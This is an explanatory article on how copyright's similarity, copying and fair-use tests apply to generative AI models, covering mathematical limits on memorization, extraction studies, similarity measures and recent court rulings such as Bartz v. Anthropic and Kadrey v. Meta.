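# Copyright's similarity and transformation tests and formal limits on what a model takes from one training item

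## What infringement requires and what a generative model does

Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy and adapt it. A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or music. Its developers build it by adjusting many numerical settings until the program fits a large collection of existing works, many of them under copyright. Suppose the collection includes a novel, and a user later asks the model for a story. A judge in an infringement case would want to know whether the story copies the novelist's own expression, while a mathematician would want to know how much the chance of getting that story depended on the novel's presence in the collection. The two questions sound alike, and computer scientists have proposed definitions that would let an answer to the mathematician's question help answer the judge's.

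On 27 October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal district court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss a group of authors' claims that outputs of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, infringe their copyrights. Stein relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's fantasy novels, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). One was a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. The other was an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*, according to Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*. Stein held that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it took over the novel's "setting, plot, and characters", in a passage reprinted by the litigation-tracking site Chat GPT Is Eating the World in *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion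 to dismiss claim* (2025). "Substantially similar" is the legal term for having taken enough protected expression to infringe. The ruling lets the claim proceed but does not decide whether the summary meets that test. Stein also remarked that most of the authors' other examples were much less detailed.

### What the owner must prove

The usual statement of the elements of infringement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). The plaintiff must prove ownership of a valid copyright and "copying of constituent elements of the work that are original". The second element requires that the defendant copied from the work rather than arriving at the same thing independently, and that the copied material is of a kind that copyright protects.

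Copyright owners seldom have direct evidence of copying, so they usually argue that the alleged copier had access to the earlier work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see it, and that the two works are similar. For a model, access means training on the work or on something derived from it, such as a long plot summary on a fan site. For the authors suing OpenAI, alleging access was enough at this stage to satisfy the requirement of actual copying, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains.

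The 1991 case shows that copying can occur without infringement. Rural, a small telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist, which published directories for larger areas, asked for a licence to use the listings. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four for fictitious subscribers whom Rural had planted to catch copyists. Feist had clearly copied, but Rural lost because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which a compiler finds rather than creates, and putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity.

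That result rests on a distinction that applies throughout copyright law, between ideas and facts and the way they are expressed. The Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", in whatever form an author describes it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the distinction to President Ford's memoirs, saying that other writers could take the bare historical facts but not Ford's "subjective descriptions and portraits of public figures". The distinction is harder to draw in fiction. Anyone may write about noble families fighting over a throne, but a writer who uses Martin's particular characters and the course of their quarrels is in a much weaker legal position, even if every sentence is new.

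The amount of rewording needed to avoid infringement therefore depends on the work. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from "thin" to "thick" protection. A news article that mainly conveys facts gets thin protection, which covers only literal or nearly literal copying. A novel with developed characters gets thick protection, and a thorough paraphrase of it may still infringe. Courts first set aside unprotected material, including the stock scenes and characters of a genre, and then compare what is left, using tests that vary from one court to another.

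Because infringement requires actual copying, independent creation is a complete answer to a claim of infringement, however close the resemblance. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who have never heard of each other and write the same poem. The Court's point was that both poems are original, since originality does not require novelty, but it also follows that neither poet infringes the other's copyright, because neither copied. In patent law, by contrast, a later inventor who never saw the patent can still infringe it. In a 1970 greeting-card case, a federal appeals court put the copying requirement in terms of cause: the similarity "must have been caused by" the defendant's copying.

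Copying may still be lawful if it is fair use. Courts consider this defence only after the owner has shown copying, and the defendant has to establish it. Courts weigh several factors, including the effect on the market for the work and whether the use was transformative, meaning it had a further purpose or a different character from the original's.

### Training copies, weights and outputs

A copyright owner can allege copying at three points in a model's development and use, and a defense that works at one point may fail at another.

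Developers copy works when they assemble training data and again when they use it. They download the works, convert them to other formats, filter them, move them to fast storage and load them in batches during training. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a report on training generative models, finds that these steps clearly involve the owner's right of reproduction, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute it. The dispute over training copies is therefore mostly about fair use. A developer who downloads a novel has copied it even if the finished model never outputs any of its text.

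A copy may also exist in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed in the finished model. If the weights encode a novel well enough for someone to extract it, they may themselves be a copy, and anyone who downloads them may be making another. The U.S. Copyright Office takes the view that copying the weights infringes only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report that a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of certain song lyrics, that an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that no U.S. court had yet decided whether a model is a copy.

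Claims about outputs look most like an ordinary infringement case, because a court compares the text the model produced with the text it was trained on. Judge Stein's ruling concerns outputs. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) also concerns outputs. It gives the first definition written specifically to match the elements of infringement, and it expressly leaves aside both the training copies and fair use. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending suits. Most challenge training, though a growing number challenge outputs, and a mathematical limit on outputs would not help a developer much in a suit over training.

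### A model as a set of probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The U.S. Copyright Office borrows an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in which a model given "Twinkle twinkle" will most likely continue with "little star" because those are the words most likely to follow in the body of public text. A separate rule then chooses a token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most probable one. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

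The finished model and its rule for choosing tokens together assign a probability to every possible output *y* after every possible prompt *x*. This is written *p*(*y*|*x*), "the probability of *y* given *x*". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will produce the passage about 61 per cent of the time. At 0.9 per token the figure is half of one per cent, and at 0.5 it is about one in a quadrillion. A model therefore regularly produces a long passage verbatim only when it gives almost every correct token a probability close to 1.

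High probability alone does not prove that a model took a passage from a particular book. "Little star" is probable because the rhyme appears in so many places. The natural way to estimate how probable the passage would have been without the book in the training data is to compare the model with a reference model that never had access to the book. The reference model corresponds to the poet who never heard of the other poet. If it would produce the passage just as often, the resemblance has some cause other than the book.

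The comparison uses the ratio of the two probabilities, usually expressed as a base-2 logarithm in bits, so each additional bit doubles the ratio. The table gives an invented case with one prompt and three possible outputs. Real models have vastly more possible outputs, with far smaller probabilities.

| Output | Model trained on the novel | Reference model | Ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage from the novel | 1/4 | 1/64 | 16 | 4 |
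| An unrelated story | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Another unrelated story | 1/4 | 31/64 | 0.52 | −0.95 |

Training on the novel made the passage sixteen times as likely, a difference of 4 bits. It left the probability of one other story unchanged and lowered that of the last, since the probabilities must add up to one. A divergence is a single number for the distance between the two models. It can be the largest entry in the last column, which is 4 bits, or the average entry weighted by how often the trained model produces each output, which is only 0.76 bits. The average can therefore be small even when one output has become far more likely.

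A count of bits does not show whether a model took protected expression. If a model reproduced the four invented subscribers in Rural's directory, the ratio of its probability for those listings to that of a model trained without the directory would be enormous. That would be excellent evidence of copying, yet Feist copied the same listings without infringing. The ratio measures dependence on facts and ideas as well as on expression. Haviv and colleagues similarly object that theorems showing a model must hold some information about its training data do not establish whether that information is expression.

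Another difference is that a court judges one particular output, whereas the mathematician's statement covers all the outputs a prompt might produce, most of which nobody will ever see.

### Guarantees and tests

Evidence about how much a model depends on a work is either a guarantee or a test. A guarantee is a proven upper limit on that dependence for every case it covers. A test tries the model on some chosen cases.

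We can build a guarantee from the table. Suppose one can prove that, for a given prompt, no output is more than *k* bits likelier under the trained model than under the reference model. Each output's probability is then at most 2^*k* times its probability under the reference model. Summing these inequalities over all the outputs that a court would call substantially similar to the novel shows that the total probability of producing any of them is also at most 2^*k* times what it would be under the reference model. Vyas and colleagues prove this and base their definition of near access-freeness on it. If the limit is 10 bits and the reference model produces something similar once in a billion tries, the trained model does so at most about once in a million.

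Reaching this conclusion doesn't require testing prompts or defining exactly where substantial similarity begins, because the inequality holds for any set of outputs. But someone must prove the limit of *k* bits, and the reference model must have had no access to the novel. The result can also be true but useless. If the reference model would produce a similar text once in 500 tries, the same 10 bits give a "probability" of at most 2.05, which rules out nothing. Mathematicians call such a bound vacuous.

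A researcher can test a finished model for copying without knowing how its developers trained it. One clear success proves that copying can happen, but a failure proves much less. Lemley and Cooper describe how a short snippet from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book was enough to make Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book. They tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, and got no near-verbatim text with prompts of any length they tried. However, the output named characters from the novel whom the prompt had not mentioned, so the model had evidently retained something of the book that a search for matching sentences would have missed.

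A correct completion does not by itself show copying, because a model can also complete a text by predicting well. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 comparable passages written after its training ended. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the later ones, so prediction alone would account for roughly a quarter of the apparent copying. With 50 tokens the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, which separates copying from prediction much more clearly. The design resembles the comparison with a reference model, except that it changes the text instead of the model.

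A passage that clears the baseline counts as evidence of memorization, the retention of information specific to that passage. Failure to clear it is inconclusive, according to Cooper and colleagues, because another prompt or another rule for choosing tokens might have produced the passage. Testing therefore gives a lower bound on how common copying is, and better methods can only raise it. Repeated sampling can also give an upper bound, but only for the prompt tested. If a thousand independent samples from one prompt contain no copying, the chance of copying on that prompt is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Each new prompt needs its own samples, and a developer cannot test every prompt that users will think of.

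## Substantial similarity in court and as a measured quantity

A mathematical limit on copying can cover any set of outputs, but applying it to a lawsuit requires first deciding which outputs count as copies. U.S. judges and juries decide that by comparing two works, and the federal appeals courts, called circuits, prescribe different ways to compare them. Some computer scientists have tried to express part of the comparison as a number. Others leave it to the law. Aloni Cohen's definition of clean-room protection, for example, treats similarity as an unspecified function.

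### How courts compare two works

The ordinary-observer test comes from *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 Second Circuit decision. Ira Arnstein, a songwriter, accused Cole Porter of taking his melodies. The court required Arnstein to prove first that Porter copied from him, and then that Porter took enough for the copying to be improper. To prove copying, he could use evidence of access, similarities between the songs, and the opinions of musical experts. To decide whether the copying was improper, jurors listen as ordinary members of the audience and judge whether the defendant took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" (quoted in Lemley and Cooper).

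*Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) lists four other circuits that use the test with minor variations. It also reports Lemley's objection that the court gave the experts the wrong job, because an ordinary listener can notice that one song copies another, but it may take an expert to tell whether the copying was improper.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, has used a two-part test since a 1977 case against McDonald's. The copyright owner has to win both parts. The extrinsic part compares objective elements such as plot, themes, dialogue and setting. A judge may decide it with the help of experts, according to IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), a notice from a law-school institute. In the intrinsic part, the jury judges whether an ordinary observer would find the works similar in their "total concept and feel". Experts may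 not give opinions on that question, according to Lathrop GPM's *Judges Call to Fundamentally Overhaul the Ninth Circuit's Test for Copyright Infringement*.

The Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) shows that a jury's impression can decide a case. The photographer Jeffrey Sedlik sued the tattoo artist Kat Von D over a tattoo on a client's arm, which he said infringed his portrait of Miles Davis. The jury found no intrinsic similarity. On 2 January 2026 three appeals judges upheld the verdict without considering the extrinsic part, because failure on the intrinsic part was enough to defeat the claim, according to Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026). Two of the three wrote separately that the circuit should drop the intrinsic test. They objected, among other things, that an appeals court can hardly review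 a jury's impression, so an owner who loses on it has almost no recourse.

The court vacated that ruling in June 2026 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Law360, *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight*). Sedlik's lawyer has since urged the larger panel to abandon the intrinsic test (Law360, *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*). The panel does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

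Many other circuits require the court to filter out unprotected elements first, but the Ninth Circuit does not always do so. On the day of the Sedlik ruling, it decided *Yonay v. Paramount*, a dispute over *Top Gun: Maverick*, at summary judgment, where a judge can end a case without a trial. Hong's *Top Gun and all that jazz* describes the filtering in that case as strict. A jury applying the intrinsic test may do no filtering. The outcome for the same two works could therefore depend on whether the case reaches a jury.

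The most explicit filtering procedure comes from a software case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1992. Computer Associates sold a job scheduler for IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, passed the scheduler's requests to whichever of three operating systems the machine was running. A programmer named Arney left for Altai, took the ADAPTER source code with him, and used it for about 30 per cent of a similar Altai component called OSCAR. When Altai learned of this, it had programmers who had never worked on OSCAR rewrite the copied parts without Arney's involvement. Altai did not dispute the copying in the first version, but Computer Associates argued that the rewritten version still took ADAPTER's structure.

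The court proceeded in three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** Describe the original program at several levels, from the code itself up to its overall purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, remove ideas, elements that efficiency or compatibility dictated, and anything in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** Set what remains of the original against the accused program.

Most of what the two programs still shared came from the need to work with IBM's operating systems. After filtering, the court found no remaining similarity. Scheffler and colleagues point out that the last step can be hard even when the filtering is perfect, because someone still has to judge how important the copied material was. Courts have since used similar filtering for advertisements, architecture and dolls, and the Tenth Circuit uses the three steps in all its copyright cases.

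| Test | What goes in | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| *Arnstein*, copying | Evidence of access; similarities of any kind | Jury, with expert help |
| *Arnstein*, improper appropriation | The two works as an ordinary audience experiences them | Jury, as lay listeners or readers |
| Ninth Circuit, extrinsic | Objective elements of both works | Often a judge, with expert help |
| Ninth Circuit, intrinsic | Both works as wholes | Jury, without expert opinion |
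| *Altai* | The original after filtering, and the accused work | Judge filters, often with experts; judge or jury compares |

Apart from the question of copying in *Arnstein*, the similarity tests compare two finished works, and the result does not depend on how likely the defendant was to produce the second work without the first.

A work gets thin or thick protection depending on what remains after filtering. Haviv and colleagues illustrate thin protection with a case about photographs of a vodka bottle. Two ordinary product shots of the same bottle will look alike because the bottle and the conventions of product photography leave the photographer few choices. The copyright owner can stop someone from duplicating the photograph but not from taking a similar one. Their example of thick protection is a case about the Batmobile, which the court treated as a character. A character that distinctive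 stays protected in a new story or a different medium.

The amount of protection can also change over time. Courts filter out unprotected elements as of the date of the alleged infringement. By then, an original element may have lost protection by becoming an industry standard or a genre convention, and a character may have gained protection as its owner developed it. A single cut-off for similarity would therefore be wrong for many works, and could become wrong for a work it once fitted.

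### Counting shared words and pixels

The simplest way to measure similarity between two texts is edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Another measure is the share of words, or runs of words, that the texts have in common. Both take little computation and work well for finding long verbatim passages, but they do badly on the cases that courts find hard.

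Counting shared words can miss copying, and it can also flag passages that neither author owns. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The old captain burned his ships so that nobody could sail home," and a copier rewrites it as "So no one might return, the aged commander set fire to the fleet." The sentences share only the words "the" and "so". If the copier reworded the whole novel this way, a word count would find almost nothing. In two crime novels, the passages where a detective reads a suspect his rights may match word for word, though neither novelist owns them.

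Scheffler and colleagues note that a copied novel and a copied list of facts both have an edit distance of zero from their originals, although the first copy infringes and the second may not. They also note that reordering or translating a text produces a large edit distance but adds little that is new.

An embedding avoids some of these problems. It is a procedure, usually a neural network, that turns each text or image into a list of numbers so that items with similar content get similar lists. A paraphrase therefore tends to get a list similar to its source's. An independent work on the same subject or in the same style may also get a similar list, because an embedding does not separate protected content from the rest. Embeddings detect more paraphrases than word counts do, but they also produce more false alarms from stock material.

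Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, got such false alarms from image measures. They searched 2,500 human artworks for the closest match to each of 5,000 generated pictures, half from Stable Diffusion and half from the older Latent Diffusion. They flagged a match if it was closer than 99 per cent of the closest matches between human artworks in the same style. A measure that compares embeddings flagged nothing. Two others, which compare pixel structure and low-level visual features, flagged seven pictures, all from Latent Diffusion.

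None of the seven generated pictures was a copy. Five resembled a religious scene by Correggio only in their warm colours and soft textures. Another was brightly coloured but matched a dark, muted painting from 1921 because the brushwork had a similar density. Setting the threshold at the level of resemblance between human artworks kept false positives few, but it would also miss a picture that redrew a protected character in a new pose. The search covered only 2,500 artworks, so it could not find copies of anything else in the training data.

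### Similarity as a saving in description length

Scheffler and colleagues propose a measure that leaves the filtering to lawyers and puts a number on the comparison. Call the original *x* and the accused work *y*. The parties first settle on some background material, which includes the unprotected parts of both works and any other relevant works, such as public-domain books. Then each side writes a computer program that outputs *y*. The owner's program may use the background and the whole of *x*. The alleged copier's program may use only the background. The cost of a program is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs. The measure, which they call derivation similarity, is a difference in cost:

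*derivation similarity = cost of producing y without x − cost of producing y with x*

The measure is close to zero if the original's expression doesn't help produce the accused work. For an outright copy, it rises to nearly the full bit count for writing *y* from the background alone. Without the logarithm, a very short program could get a low bit count by trying every possible text until one matched a published fingerprint of the work. With the logarithm, searching through 2^100 texts adds 100 bits, which cancels the advantage of being short.

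Suppose a novelist says that a short story paraphrases one of her chapters. This table gives invented figures for her case and, in the other two rows, for contrasting cases.

| Accused work | Cost without the original's expression | Cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close paraphrase of the chapter | 90,000 bits | 25,000 bits | 65,000 bits |
| New story from the same premise | 90,000 bits | 89,600 bits | 400 bits |
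| Verbatim copy of a list of facts | 200 bits | 200 bits | 0 bits |

In the first row, the alleged copier's program has to contain almost the whole story. The program is 89,970 bits long, and its running time of about a billion steps adds 30. The owner's program can start from the chapter and record only the changes. In the second row, the premise is already in the background, so having the chapter hardly helps. In the third, the facts are in the background too, and both programs print them. Edit distance would rank the list of facts as the closest copy of the three.

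Scheffler and colleagues leave it to the courts to decide, case by case, whether 65,000 bits is too much, and say that their measure should not decide infringement as a whole. They do read one court case, about the part numbers on screws, as suggesting a minimum, so that a saving worth no more than a short phrase should not count.

The choice of background matters at least as much as the threshold. If the judge rules that the chapter's sequence of events is an unprotected idea, it goes into the background. The number of bits needed without the chapter might then fall from 90,000 to 40,000, which cuts the saving to 15,000, although neither text has changed. The saving therefore depends on a ruling about what copyright protects, which the parties often dispute. Scheffler and colleagues accept this. They want to free judges to concentrate on filtering, and they suggest that owners can narrow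 their own claims by conceding material to the background.

Conceding material also makes it easier to detect a small but real saving when both costs are very large. Missing such a saving hurts the owner. No one can compute the lowest possible cost in general, so the result depends on how good a program each side writes. Both sides have reason to write an efficient one, because a wasteful program weakens their own case.

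The evidence that the measure agrees with the courts is limited. Scheffler and colleagues reach the courts' result in six decided cases, including *Feist* and *Altai*, but the defendant won all six. They also argue that the savings would be small without writing the programs and measuring them. This approach can show that the measure would clear people who took only facts and ideas, but not that it would identify a skilful paraphrase or how large a saving a typical infringing work would produce. The saving in bits closely matches *k*, the quantity limited by near access-freeness, although Scheffler and colleagues measure one finished work and exclude programs that use randomness.

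### What evidence of access adds

Courts also use similarity as evidence that the defendant copied at all. For nearly a century, some courts applied an "inverse ratio rule", under which an owner with stronger proof of access could win with less similarity. Critics said the rule improperly made infringement easier to prove, and the Ninth Circuit abandoned it in 2020 in a case about Led Zeppelin. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (Chiba-Okabe, 2024) proves that one version of the rule is correct, but that version concerns only whether the defendant copied, not whether the defendant took too much.

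The proof starts from the fact that nobody can copy a work without access to it. The probability of copying, given the evidence, is therefore a product:

*P(copying) = P(copying, if there was access) × P(access)*

The first factor, the probability of copying given access, depends on how similar the works are. The second, the probability of access, depends on the similarity and on any separate evidence of access. In most civil cases the owner needs the product of the two to be above one half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two songs are moderately similar, so that copying is 60 per cent likely if the defendant had heard the first one. If the owner gave him a recording, access might be 95 per cent likely. The product is then 57 per cent, and the owner succeeds on this point. If access is only 50 per cent likely, the product is 30 per cent and she fails. A closer resemblance might raise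 the first factor to 90 per cent and, because close resemblance is itself evidence of access, the second to 60 per cent. The product would then be 54 per cent, and she would succeed.

Beyond the need for access, the proof relies on three assumptions:

- If there was access, closer similarity never makes copying less likely. This can fail when both songs draw on the same folk tune.
- Neither closer similarity nor stronger evidence of access ever makes access less likely.
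- Separate evidence of access affects the probability of copying only by way of access. An email in which the defendant asks for the recording so that he can borrow its chorus would break this assumption, because it also shows what he meant to do.

Chiba-Okabe also points out that moderate evidence of access and moderate similarity cannot add up to a strong case, contrary to a common defence of the rule. The product of two probabilities is never larger than the smaller one, so two weak pieces of evidence remain weak when combined. Strong evidence of either access or similarity can make up for only a modest shortfall in the other.

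If the developer of a generative model admits training on a novel, the second factor is 1 and the rule adds nothing. Some courts also used the rule to relax the test of whether the defendant took too much, but Chiba-Okabe finds no clear justification for this, and the proof does not provide one.

### Comparing whole bodies of work

Mukherjee and Chang's main proposal, published in January 2026, is to compare two collections of works, such as a generator's pictures and a set of human paintings, instead of comparing works in pairs. They test whether the same creative process could have produced both collections. They convert every picture to an embedding, add the average similarity between pictures within the first collection to the average within the second, and subtract twice the average similarity between pictures from different collections. If both collections come from the same process,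 the result should be near zero. To see whether a result is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the pictures between the collections 500 times and recompute the result each time.

Mukherjee and Chang ran the test on ten styles of art, with 250 pictures per style from each of three sources: human artists, Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion. Human and generated art differed in all ten styles, and chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1 per cent of the time. They found no difference between two halves of the works from one source. Six to ten pictures from each side were usually enough to detect the gap, although people in an earlier study could tell such images from human art only about 58 per cent of the time. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the generators mostly blend learned patterns instead of reproducing their training images.

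The measurements are convincing, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Mukherjee and Chang compared human artworks with degraded versions of the same works. The test showed no difference with mild noise but did show one with heavy noise, in all three styles tested. A machine that only made bad copies could therefore pass as distinct. Mukherjee and Chang also found that the gap between generated and human art more than doubled from Latent Diffusion to a 2025 model, and they take this as a sign that better models are not simply better copiers. But they note that newer models tend toward photorealism, and a drift from painting to photography would widen the gap even if the models had not become more original. They also lacked the generators' actual training data and used the human artworks as a stand-in.

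The size of the gap also depends heavily on the embedding. For Stable Diffusion, it averaged 0.235 with an embedding trained on captioned web images, but only 0.047 with the one Stable Diffusion uses to generate pictures. Both gaps were statistically significant, but a court would get very different measures of how distinct the pictures are depending on which embedding it used.

Even a perfect version of the test could not show that a particular picture is not a copy. Mukherjee and Chang explain why by treating a generator's output as a mixture in which a fraction ε of the pictures are copies of training works and the rest are new. Under the formula for the gap, the copies reduce the gap only to (1 − ε)² of its value without them. If one picture in a hundred is a copy, the generator keeps 98 per cent of the score it would have had with no copies, yet at a million pictures a day it produces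 ten thousand copies. Mukherjee and Chang therefore recommend a separate search for individual copies. An owner who sues over one picture would need the result of that search, because the score for the whole collection would be almost the same whether or not her picture was among the copies.

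## Transformative use and the rulings on AI training

Suits over training mostly depend on fair use, since the developer's copying is seldom in doubt. U.S. judges have ruled on that defence in three leading AI cases, finding the use highly transformative in two suits over language models and barely transformative in one over a legal search engine. The search engine never showed its users the copied text, so keeping copied text out of the output is not enough to make a use transformative.

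### The four factors

The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh, summarised here after the law firm Klehr Harrison:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or nonprofit.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work.
3. How much of the work the copier used, and how substantial a part it was.
4. The effect of the use on the work's value or potential market.

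Judges have no formula for combining the factors, though they usually give the first and fourth the most weight. Under the second, copying a technical manual is easier to excuse than copying a novel. Under the third, taking a whole work normally counts against the copier, but less so if the purpose required it. Under the fourth, a judge considers how the defendant's copying affects the market for the work, and also what would happen to that market if copying of that kind became widespread.

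Whether a use is transformative is part of the first factor, but the answer affects the others. A search engine has to copy whole documents to index them, so its purpose helps excuse the amount it copies. A use with a new purpose is also less likely to cost the owner sales. If the important facts are undisputed, a judge can weigh all four factors at summary judgment, and all three AI rulings came at that stage.

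### From new meaning to a specific purpose

The term "transformative" comes from a 1990 article by Pierre Leval, a federal judge. The Supreme Court adopted it in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), where the rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the publisher refused permission. The Court asked whether the parody merely replaced the original or altered it with "new expression, meaning, or message". A parodist has to borrow enough for listeners to recognise the target, so the group had a reason to take the song's opening line and bass riff.

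The Court added that the more transformative a work is, the less its commercial character counts against it. It also said that copyright protects a song's owner against a parody that substitutes for the song, but not against one that ruins demand by making the song look ridiculous. The Court sent the case back partly because nobody had produced evidence on whether the parody harmed the market for non-parody rap versions of the song.

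Under *Campbell*, a judge could look for transformation by comparing the two works, but that approach did not fit search engines, which add nothing to the works they copy. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), Leval himself wrote the Second Circuit's opinion on Google's scanning of more than 20 million library books. Google let the public search the full text and see snippets about an eighth of a page long. The court found this use highly transformative, even though Google added no new expression, because the search tool supplied information about the books, not the books themselves.

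The court also examined how much text a determined user could get. Google permanently withheld parts of every book from display, and after weeks of work, researchers for the authors had assembled no more than 16 per cent of a book, in scattered fragments. Leval accepted that some people would find the fact they wanted in a snippet and never buy the book, but he gave that loss little weight because the author does not own the fact. Google copied every page and won partly because the public could read so few of them, which is why AI developers stress the difference between what they copy internally and what users receive.

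The Supreme Court narrowed the inquiry in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use the photograph once, as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made a series from it. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put another picture from the series on the cover of a commemorative issue, but Goldsmith received nothing.

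The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into an impersonal icon. The Court held that this was not enough. It considered only the licence for the magazine cover, where the picture and the photograph had substantially the same purpose because each could illustrate a magazine story about Prince. When the purposes are that close and the use is commercial, the first factor is likely to go against the copier unless there is some other justification for the copying. The Court gave no opinion on whether Warhol was entitled to make the pictures or whether a museum could show them.

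Under *Warhol*, therefore, whether a work is transformative depends on the particular use. The same picture may be transformative on a museum wall but not on a magazine cover. The decision also ties the first factor more closely to substitution, because a copy that serves the original's purpose is more likely to replace it. New meaning still counts, but only as part of comparing the purposes, which must differ substantially. A film of a novel always adds expression, but the novelist still has the right to license the adaptation. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority gave Warhol's artistic contribution almost no role.

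### Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco issued the first of the two rulings on language models on 23 June 2025. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. It kept the files as a permanent central library and used parts of it for training.

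Alsup analysed each use separately. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) reports that he called training "exceedingly transformative". Elsewhere in the order he called it transformative "spectacularly so", according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Law360. ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* describes the purpose he identified as training models to return new text. Alsup compared the models to an aspiring writer who studies books "to turn a hard corner and create something different".

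Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a different reason. Anthropic had replaced paper copies it owned with more convenient digital ones and distributed no extra copies, as the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) explains. The pirated library was not fair use, and Alsup let that claim proceed towards trial. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle it. Sookman notes that Alsup left open whether downloading a pirated book solely to train on it could be fair.

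The authors did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to stop such outputs, and Alsup said the authors would have had a different case if users had received infringing text. For the purposes of the ruling, he also accepted the authors' contention that the trained models kept compressed copies of their books, a question on which the courts in *GEMA v. OpenAI* and *Getty Images v. Stability AI* later disagreed. His finding of transformation therefore rested on the purpose of training and on a separate filter keeping infringing text from users, and did not depend on the model retaining little of any book.

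Alsup found no market harm from training. The authors feared a flood of competing books. He answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also produce competing books, and that copyright law does not prevent this kind of harm. The authors also pointed to lost fees for training licences. Alsup accepted that a market for such licences might develop but said it "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", as quoted by the law firm Kilpatrick.

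### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days later, in the same courthouse, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman. Meta had discussed licences with publishers, then downloaded the authors' books from pirate libraries and trained its Llama models on them. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the use was highly transformative. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or instruction, whereas they might use Llama to edit an email, translate a document or write a computer program.

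Chhabria took market harm far more seriously and considered three ways training might hurt the authors. The first was that Llama might reproduce their books. He rejected this because the model produced no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to make it repeat its training data. That is far less than the 16 per cent available from Google's snippets, and nobody could use it as a substitute for buying the book.

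The figure of 50 words covers only the plaintiffs' books and the prompts the experts tried, not everything Llama could repeat, as Lemley and Cooper's result with the first *Harry Potter* book shows. J.K. Rowling was not a plaintiff, and a court considering her book would have faced different evidence.

Lost licence fees were the second possible harm. Chhabria, like Alsup, refused to count them because the reasoning would be circular. Any copier could have paid for a licence, so any owner could prove harm by pointing to the unpaid fee. But the owner has a right to that fee only if the use is not fair, which is what the judge is trying to decide.

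The third harm was market dilution. A model trained on novels may help people produce so many new ones that the original authors sell fewer books, even if none of the new novels copies protected expression. Chhabria thought this argument could win in many cases, though he expected the effect to vary with the kind of work. Readers would probably still buy a famous novelist's books, but a flood of cheap romances or thrillers might keep a new author from finding readers. He reasoned that courts had not faced the problem before because no earlier kind of copying had let one company generate so many competing works.

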